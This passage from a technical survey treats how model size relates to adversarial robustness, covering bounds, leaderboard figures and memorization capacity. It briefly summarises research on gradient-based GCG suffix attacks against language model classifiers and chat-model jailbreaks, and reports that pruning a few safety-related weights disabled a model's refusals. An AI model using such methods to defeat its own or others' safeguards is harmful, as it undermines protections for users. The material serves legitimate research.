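The factor d can disappear when isoperimetry fails. Suppose the inputs are the vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, each equally likely, with d = 1 million and n = 10,000. A model can store the position of each training input's 1 in 20 bits and the label in one more, for a total of 210,000 bits, whereas nd is 10 billion. Cones of radius 1/2 around the stored inputs then fit nearly all the labels with L = 2. Isoperimetry fails here because a smooth function can take the values 1 and −1 on these inputs in any pattern.

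Wu and colleagues also prove that L must be at least of order ε · n^(1/d), however large the model is. Many points in a low-dimensional ball must lie close together, and a function that fits different noisy labels at neighbouring points must be steep. For 60,000 points, n^(1/d) is about 3 in ten dimensions but only 1.01 in 784, so the bound matters only when n is exponential in d.

Distributions that concentrate less sharply than Gaussians fall between these cases. Peter (2026) obtains the original rate √(nd/w) for them in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, but only for models whose weights hold at most about 88 bits per training example, counted as in the rounding argument. He proves that some such cap is necessary. This version therefore rules out smooth fits by models of up to order n bits, but does not show that a smooth fit requires order nd. His other extensions cover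 mixtures of distributions, models with several outputs and inputs that depend on earlier ones.

### From smooth functions to robust classifiers

A classifier that outputs only 1 or −1 jumps at its decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Many classifiers take the sign of a smooth score, but the score's Lipschitz constant is no substitute, because dividing the score by 1,000 also divides the constant by 1,000 without changing any classification.

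The bound for exact fits also applies to classifiers that fit every training input robustly. Suppose a classifier gives each training input the right label and keeps that label under every change of length less than r. The signed distance to its decision boundary, divided by r and cut off at 1 and −1, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r and fits the training labels exactly. Each classifier yields one such function, so the bound applies with L = 1/r. Robustly fitting random labels on the 60,000 Gaussian inputs with r = 1/2 therefore takes at least 4.2 million bits.

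von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, study the average distance S from an input to the decision boundary, which they call class stability. Suppose a collection has 2^p classifiers, with p at least of order n. If one of them has a training error clearly below the lowest true risk in the collection, then with high probability

S ≤ constant · max(√(p/(nd)), 1/√d).

The constant depends on how far the training error falls below that risk. The bound also assumes that the inputs form a connected region and that the set of inputs labelled 1 includes its boundary. Without these conditions, von Berg and colleagues obtain only p/(n√d) in place of the maximum. A constant average distance then requires a model with on the order of n√d bits instead of nd.

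The 1/√d term is a weak restriction. The average distance from a point to a flat boundary through the centre of the Gaussian distribution is already about 0.8/√d, or 0.028 for d = 784.

A small S also implies a high robust risk. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction S/r of inputs are at least r from the boundary. The classifier gives both answers within distance r of every other input, and one of them must be wrong. The robust risk at a distance slightly greater than r is therefore at least 1 − S/r. With S = 0.03 and r = 0.1, the attacker succeeds on at least 70% of inputs.

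Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust performance on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove part of the connection for models with real-valued outputs. If the attacker can move an input by r, a model whose training error is σ² − ε has a training error under attack of at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lr)². On new data its error is at least σ² with or without an attack, so the gap between the two is at least

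σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lr)².

With σ² = 0.25, a training error of 0.09 and Lr = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Without an attack it would be at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so this lower bound reflects overfitting to noise and does not isolate the effect of requiring robustness. More and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, then derive a Lipschitz bound of order n^(1/d) that does not involve the number of weights.

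A large model may also fail to be smooth. Peter cites work by Bombari and co-authors on random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. In their setting, these models are not robust at any size, but certain other models become robust once w is of order nd.

### Robust accuracy can require exponentially many weights

The law concerns models that overfit noisy data. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, instead ask how large a network must be to have low robust risk when the labels contain no noise. If the only assumption is that the two classes lie a fixed distance apart, some tasks require a number of weights exponential in d even for ordinary accuracy. To isolate how many weights robustness adds, they construct a task that a flat boundary solves perfectly.

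The construction starts with a grid of K^(d−1) points in the plane where the last coordinate equals 1/2. Each point is shifted slightly up if its label is 1 and slightly down if its label is −1, and the labels can follow any pattern. A model for unaltered inputs can classify them by comparing the last coordinate with 1/2. But an attacker can move every point back into the plane, so a robust model must find the label from the other d − 1 coordinates. To do that, it must store all or most of the labels.

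The last coordinate plays the role of the clear copy in the masked task, and the table plays the role of the mask string. With K = 10 and d = 13, the table has 10^12 entries. A model with robust risk of at most 10% gets at least 90% of the table right. A single model can do this for only about 2^(0.47 · 10^12) of the 2^(10^12) possible tables, so if a collection includes a good model for every table, specifying one of its models takes at least about 0.53 · 10^12 bits.

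Li and colleagues prove their bound for weights of unlimited precision. This allows infinitely many networks, so they use the VC dimension instead of counting networks. For a ReLU network, the VC dimension is at most roughly the square of the number of weights. Networks that solve the task for different tables may have different layouts, so the proof first embeds all networks with w weights in a single network with on the order of w³ weights. The VC dimension is then at most about w⁶, so w must be at least of order K^((d−1)/6). This bound is still exponential in d, but for the table with 10^12 entries it is only about 100 weights, ignoring constants.

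The bound holds for any model class whose VC dimension is polynomial in the number of weights. If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface in the d-dimensional input space, the required size is exponential in k instead of d, and there is a nearly matching upper bound.

This task cannot show that a larger model would help a learner in practice. If the labels in the table are random, a learner with polynomially many examples sees only a tiny fraction of them, as in the task of Degwekar and colleagues. The theorem shows that no small robust network exists, whereas the bounds of Garg and colleagues concern tasks that an efficient learner can solve with a large enough model.

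Fitting a finite training set robustly takes far fewer parameters than being robust on unseen data. For N examples whose classes are at least 2s apart, Li and colleagues construct a ReLU network with about Nd nonzero weights, up to logarithmic factors, that withstands every change of length less than s/2. They conjecture that robust accuracy drops between training and test data because of this difference in required size, not because of poor training methods. Their worst-case tasks are consistent with this conjecture but do not show that natural images have such a complicated boundary.

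### How the cost of robust memorization grows

A network robustly memorizes a data set if it gives the right label everywhere within a distance r of each training input. *The Cost of Robustness* measures how hard this is by the robustness ratio ρ, which is r divided by half the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. At ρ = 1, the regions around the closest such pair touch, so no continuous function can label both regions correctly.

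Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of weights that a ReLU network needs in the worst case is at least

(ρ² min(N, d) + 1)d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) · √N.

The first term comes from the width of the first hidden layer. Consider d inputs with label 1, each with a 1 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and the zero vector with label 2. A first layer of m neurons computes m weighted sums of the coordinates, and the input changes that leave all these sums the same form a subspace of dimension at least d − m. If a label-1 input lies closer than ρ to this subspace, the network gives the same output for some altered version of that input and some altered zero vector. The average squared distance of the label-1 inputs from the subspace is at most m/d, so at least one lies within √(m/d). A robust network therefore needs m ≥ ρ²d. Each first-layer neuron has d weights, so the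 layer has at least ρ²d² weights.

The second term comes from the VC dimension. A network that can robustly memorize any pair of nearby points can also label many points around them in every possible way. With N/2 pairs, the VC dimension is at least of order N/(1 − ρ²). It is also at most of order w², so w must be at least of order √(N/(1 − ρ²)). Each pair yields at most about d such points, or about Nd in total, so the bound from this argument can't exceed about √(Nd) weights. It reaches this maximum at ρ = √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9994 for d = 784.

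The constructions that give upper bounds project the inputs from d dimensions onto m. This shrinks the distances between inputs by a factor of about √(m/d), but the regions around them keep their radius r. The regions stay apart as long as ρ is at most 0.4√(m/d), so for d = 784 and ρ = 0.1, 49 dimensions are enough. For small ρ, about log N dimensions are enough. The network can then divide the projected space into a grid, number the cells and memorize one label per occupied cell.

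For N = 60,000 and d = 784, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds give these numbers of weights:

| Robustness ratio | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.007 | 1,100 | 27,000 |
| 0.5 | 155,000 | 2.3 billion |

At the smallest ratio, robustness requires no extra parameters. In the second row, the network may still err on an arbitrarily small fraction of each region. The large gap in the last row remains open. These figures count every entry of the weight matrices, including zeros, so they are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' count of Nd nonzero weights.

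*The Cost of Robustness* describes a 2025 result by Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir that a network only about log N neurons wide can robustly memorize N points if ρ is below 1/√d. This is consistent with the lower bound on width, because ρ²d is then less than 1. Such a network can still have many weights, since it may be very deep.

The comparison changes again when the bounds count bits instead of weights. A collection of 2^p functions has a VC dimension of at most p, because labelling p + 1 inputs in every way would take 2^(p+1) functions. The ceiling of √(Nd) weights thus corresponds to about Nd bits. For ρ = 0.5, the VC argument gives only about N bits. The isoperimetry argument gives a higher bound of 1.5 million bits, or 25 per example, on 60,000 Gaussian inputs, where ρ = 0.5 corresponds to r ≈ 0.3.

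### Compared with the hidden-string bounds

These proofs all show that a small set of models cannot cover every case that might arise at random or be constructed deliberately. The proofs differ in what the model must store and why.

| Bound | What the model stores | Requirement | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked task | Part of the mask string | Low risk when an attacker overwrites symbols at random | Bits |
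| Law of robustness | Label noise and the rough location of training inputs | Small training error and a small Lipschitz constant | Bounded real weights |
| Li and colleagues | A table of labels of exponential length | Low robust risk for small changes in distance | Real weights |
| *The Cost of Robustness* | The labels of the training set | Right answers everywhere near the training inputs | Real weights |

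In the masked task, the model needs the stored string to answer new inputs under attack. The noise in the law of robustness does not help the model answer new inputs, much like the irrelevant details in Brown and colleagues' tasks. A learner that ignored the noise might find a small, robust model, and the law would not apply to it. The masked task's bound is on the robust risk itself, so a learner cannot avoid it in this way.

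Under the law, the required size grows with n, since more examples bring more noise to fit, whereas the masked task requires the same size for any number of examples. The task's labels contain no noise, so σ² = 0 and the law gives no bound for it.

The law holds for every learner, even one with enough computing time to search all possible weights, whereas the bound for the masked task with pseudorandom strings applies only to efficient learners.

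Garg and colleagues (2022) describe their result as extending Bubeck and Sellke's to learners with limited computing time. It extends the conclusion that robustness can require more parameters, but neither theorem implies the other. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers many kinds of data and models but requires a fit below the noise level. Garg and colleagues prove theirs for every efficient learner, but only on tasks designed for the proof.

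## Model size and robustness in trained networks

Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks behave like the ones they constructed. They suggest that limits on a learner's computing time might explain why small networks are less robust than large ones, even when a small network could represent a good rule. Experiments on trained networks can test parts of this explanation by measuring how robustness changes with the number of weights and how many bits a weight holds.

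### Robust image classifiers of different sizes

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly label training images that an attack has altered. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the leaderboard's 186 models, the newest from 2024. The leader on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, correctly labels 75.28% of attacked images. The leader on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, correctly labels 62.12%. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet when there is no attack.

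Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list the sizes of 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, with their accuracy on the same 1,000 images. The attack may change each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range. The table shows four ConvNeXt networks from one research group, and three networks that share the Swin-B design but come from different groups:

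| Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 50.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.3 | 53.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 | 58.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198.1 | 60.5% |
| Swin-B, three training recipes | 87.8 | 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7% |

Within the ConvNeXt family, a network with seven times as many weights is about ten percentage points more accurate. For Swin-B, a better training recipe raises accuracy by 19 points without adding weights, so the size of the weakest Swin-B network cannot explain its low accuracy. Extra training images probably don't explain it either, because Bunzel found that 29 of the 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard use only the standard training set.

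Robustness also depends on how a network's weights are arranged. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) trained four network designs by the same procedure on 100 ImageNet categories. DenseNet-161 was the smallest, with 25.0 million weights, and the most robust at every attack strength. At the highest strength, it classified 54% of attacked images correctly, compared with 46% for VGG-16, which has 138.4 million weights.

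If robustness takes up storage, a network of fixed size should have less left for ordinary accuracy. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models are on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same design. The gap fits the storage explanation, but it would also appear if robust training reduced a network's use of informative features that are easy to alter.

### Separating size from data and computation

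Larger networks usually take more computation to train, and researchers often give them more data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), varied these factors separately on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. For images of a given quality, they fitted the formula

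loss = a/w^s + b/n^t + e,

where w is the number of weights, n is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. (The loss combines errors on unaltered and attacked images.) The first term remains even with unlimited data, so the fit does attribute some of the improvement to size alone.

With good artificial images, the best way to use ten times the computation was to train about 3.6 times as many weights on 2.7 times as many images. With the worst images, extra data helped less, so the best split was 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as many images. Previous record-holding networks were larger than the best size under this analysis. A network a third of the size was one point more accurate under attack for the same computation.

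The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, no matter how large the network is. In a small test, people also classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly and missed the rest because those images no longer looked like their original category. The benchmark, like robust risk, compares every answer with the original label, so it can count a correct description of the altered image as wrong.

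The law of robustness probably does not explain why the larger networks did better in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiment. The law covers only models that fit noise in their training data, and nearly all of these networks saw each image only once, so they had little opportunity to fit its noise.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a steadier effect of size. Attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights, and this trend seems largely independent of the training method. However, the attacks behind this figure were mostly random noise, masks and other corruptions, which do not search for the most damaging change. The models also differed in their training data.

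### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the roughly nd weights that their law requires with the sizes of trained networks, but call the comparison highly speculative. They replace d, the number of pixels, with a smaller effective dimension because real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives an estimate of about 1 million to 10 million weights for a robust network. In earlier experiments by Madry and co-authors, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. The estimate is within about an order of magnitude of these sizes. However, guessing among ten digits also gives about 10% accuracy, so the smallest networks had learnt almost nothing from robust training.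 Failed training could explain this as easily as a lack of storage.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke counted 14 million images and took the effective dimension to be about a hundredth of the roughly 200,000 pixel values per image. From these figures they estimated that a robust model needs 10 billion to 100 billion weights. Robust networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so they suggested that good robust ImageNet models might not yet exist because networks were too small.

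The leading networks on Reznik and colleagues' list have only about 200 million weights, and they get nearly 40% of attacked images wrong. This is consistent with the estimate, but the estimate is very uncertain. The standard training set for the 1,000 categories has about 1.28 million images, which lowers the range to roughly 1 billion to 9 billion weights. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measured effective dimension of about 40 for ImageNet. With that figure, nd is only 51 million, about a quarter of the number of weights in ConvNeXt-L. Current networks are therefore either far too small or already large enough, depending on the dimension used.

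The benchmarks also measure accuracy under attack on new images, whereas the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant. They limit the change to each colour value, whereas the law is stated in terms of the length of the whole change. Neither dataset has a known amount of label noise, so Bubeck and Sellke loosely interpret the noise level as the error of a reasonably good ordinary model.

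### Language models under attack

Language models cover a much wider range of sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) built text classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. One of their attacks, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens (words or parts of words) and appends them to a text.

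Without adversarial training, larger models were sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every text it had classified correctly, but fooled the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference.

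Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds, each time adding newly attacked texts to the training data. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total. With enough rounds, models of every size fell below a 5% attack success rate. The size bounds apply no matter how long training lasts, so a small model that reaches this rate with more training is not too small in their sense. This conclusion covers only the attack they tested. When they put the added tokens at the start of the text instead of the end, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

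In the preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed these data and found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grows with model size w roughly as w^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times the computation. If each example takes ten times as much computation to process, the larger model needs about 60% fewer examples. Canale notes that the training recipe varied with size, so the exponent does not isolate the effect of size.

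Results from attacks on chat models are also mixed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion weights. Attacks on larger models required more resources, but the models' robustness did not necessarily improve to the same degree. Robust risk against unbounded attackers does not account for the resources an attack requires. Canale also lists conflicting earlier results: some large models are harder to manipulate, others need fewer examples of bad behaviour before they copy it, and one comparison within model families found no relation between robustness and size from 7 billion to 70 billion weights.

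### How many bits a weight stores

Comparing the hidden-string bounds with real networks requires an estimate of how many bits a trained weight stores. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random strings. Each string has 64 tokens drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so it contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No general rule can predict such a string, so a model can predict it better than chance only if it has stored information about it.

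A model's predictions can serve as a code that gives likely strings short descriptions. If the model shortens a training string from 704 bits to 300, it has stored 404 bits about that string. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the training set and repeated the measurement with larger and larger sets. The total rose to a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity. For a network with 6.86 million weights, the plateau was about 25 million bits.

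Networks with 80,000 to 7 million weights stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight when each weight occupied 16 bits, with individual results between 2.9 and 3.9. Doubling the size of each weight to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. The headline figure is about 3.6. These values are lower bounds on capacity, because a better training method might store more in the same weights.

Other measurements give different rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier work as 2 to 4 bits per weight, with the lower figure coming from training on artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers on random labels and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of the network stays unchanged. An adapter for a Qwen2.5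 model with 1.5 billion weights stored at least 2.00 bits per adapter weight. Adapters for several smaller models measured zero on the largest data set because they had not learnt any string well enough within the allotted training steps. Such measurements therefore depend on how well training succeeded as well as on how much the adapter can store.

For the masked task with λ = 1,000 and a mask of 1 billion bits, the proof gives a minimum of about 3.5 million bits. These rates convert it into weights as follows:

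| Bits per weight | Weights for the proven minimum | Weights to store the whole mask |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (all the space in a 16-bit weight) | 220,000 | 62.5 million |
| 3.6 (random strings) | 970,000 | 280 million |
| 2 (artificial facts) | 1.75 million | 500 million |
| 0.8 (random labels) | 4.4 million | 1.25 billion |

Only the first row is a strict limit for 16-bit weights; the other rows are estimates of what ordinary training would need. At 3.6 bits per weight, the proven minimum would fit in a network far smaller than ConvNeXt-T, and the whole mask would need 1.4 times as many weights as ConvNeXt-L.

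### Compressing robust networks

Compression can show how few bits a robust model needs. ConvNeXt-L's weights take up about 3.2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits each (quantization) would reduce this to about 800 million. Removing 90% of the weights (pruning) would instead leave about 410 million bits, including 93 million to record which weights remain. If the network stayed robust after either step, the compressed size would be enough for the task.

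This would also be evidence about learning. Training a large network and then compressing it is an efficient way to learn, so the bounds of Garg and colleagues apply to the compressed network. If that network stayed robust, small networks trained from the start must have failed for some reason other than lack of storage. The most informative comparison would be to compress a robust network and an ordinary network of the same design. If robustness requires extra storage, accuracy under attack should fall sharply at a size where accuracy on unaltered inputs is still high.

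Morris and colleagues mention that language models can keep much of their usefulness with fewer than 2 bits per weight, but this concerns ordinary performance. Canale describes a result closer to the comparison, in which removing about 3% of a language model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, disabled its safety behaviour with little effect on its usefulness. Like the mask string, those weights are hardly needed for ordinary tasks. But refusing harmful requests is different from resisting altered inputs, and we cannot tell from the number of weights removed how many bits they stored.

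### An experiment with a mask of known length

At least three explanations could account for a finding that larger networks are more robust. A small network may lack room for the information it needs to withstand an attack. It may be unable to fit noisy data smoothly. Or a small robust network may exist, but ordinary training finds a robust solution more easily with more weights. The gains from better recipes and longer training favour the last explanation for the networks studied, though they do not rule out a storage limit at smaller sizes.

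To help distinguish between these explanations, one could train networks of several sizes on a task with a mask string of known length. Gradient descent would probably fail on the inner-product labels of the full masked task, so the experiment needs a simpler version. Let Q be a random string of 10 million bits. Each input contains a position u, a clear bit b and the masked bit b + Q_u (modulo 2), and the label is b. The attacker may change only the clear bit.

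As in the full task, a network needs the mask only when the clear copy is unreliable. The experimenter should replace the clear bit with a coin flip in half of the training examples, because otherwise a network could get a perfect training score by copying that bit. The experimenter then measures each network's error on new inputs with and without the replacement.

At the random-label rate of 0.8 bits per weight, a network needs about 12.5 million weights to store the whole mask. A network with 5 million weights can store 4 million bits. If it stores 40% of the mask exactly and guesses the rest, it errs on 30% of attacked inputs. A code that spreads the errors more evenly over the mask could lower that rate, but no 4-million-bit code can bring it below about 15%. The error on unaltered inputs should be near zero at every network size.

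Three changes to the experiment would then distinguish the explanations:

| Change | If storage is the limit | If smoothly fitting noise is the limit | If training is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the length of the mask | Required size doubles | No change, as the labels contain no noise | Required size may rise |
| Make some labels wrong and add more examples | No change once the data reveal the mask | Required size rises as the network fits more noise | Required size may fall |
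| Build the mask by repeating one block of 1,000 bits | Required size falls sharply | No change | Small networks may still fail |

The repeated block is the most useful of these changes because it keeps the input format and the attack the same but reduces the mask's storage to only 1,000 bits. If small networks still failed, their size could not be the reason. The experimenter could check this by setting a small network's weights by hand so that it looks up the right bit of the block.

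*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* already covers part of this experiment. Once the clear bit is useless, learning the mask amounts to memorizing one random bit per position, much like the random-label task in that paper. In those runs, the largest amount a network stored grew roughly in proportion to its number of weights. If the same holds here, the size needed for robustness should grow in proportion to the mask's length, while the size needed for ordinary accuracy stays the same.
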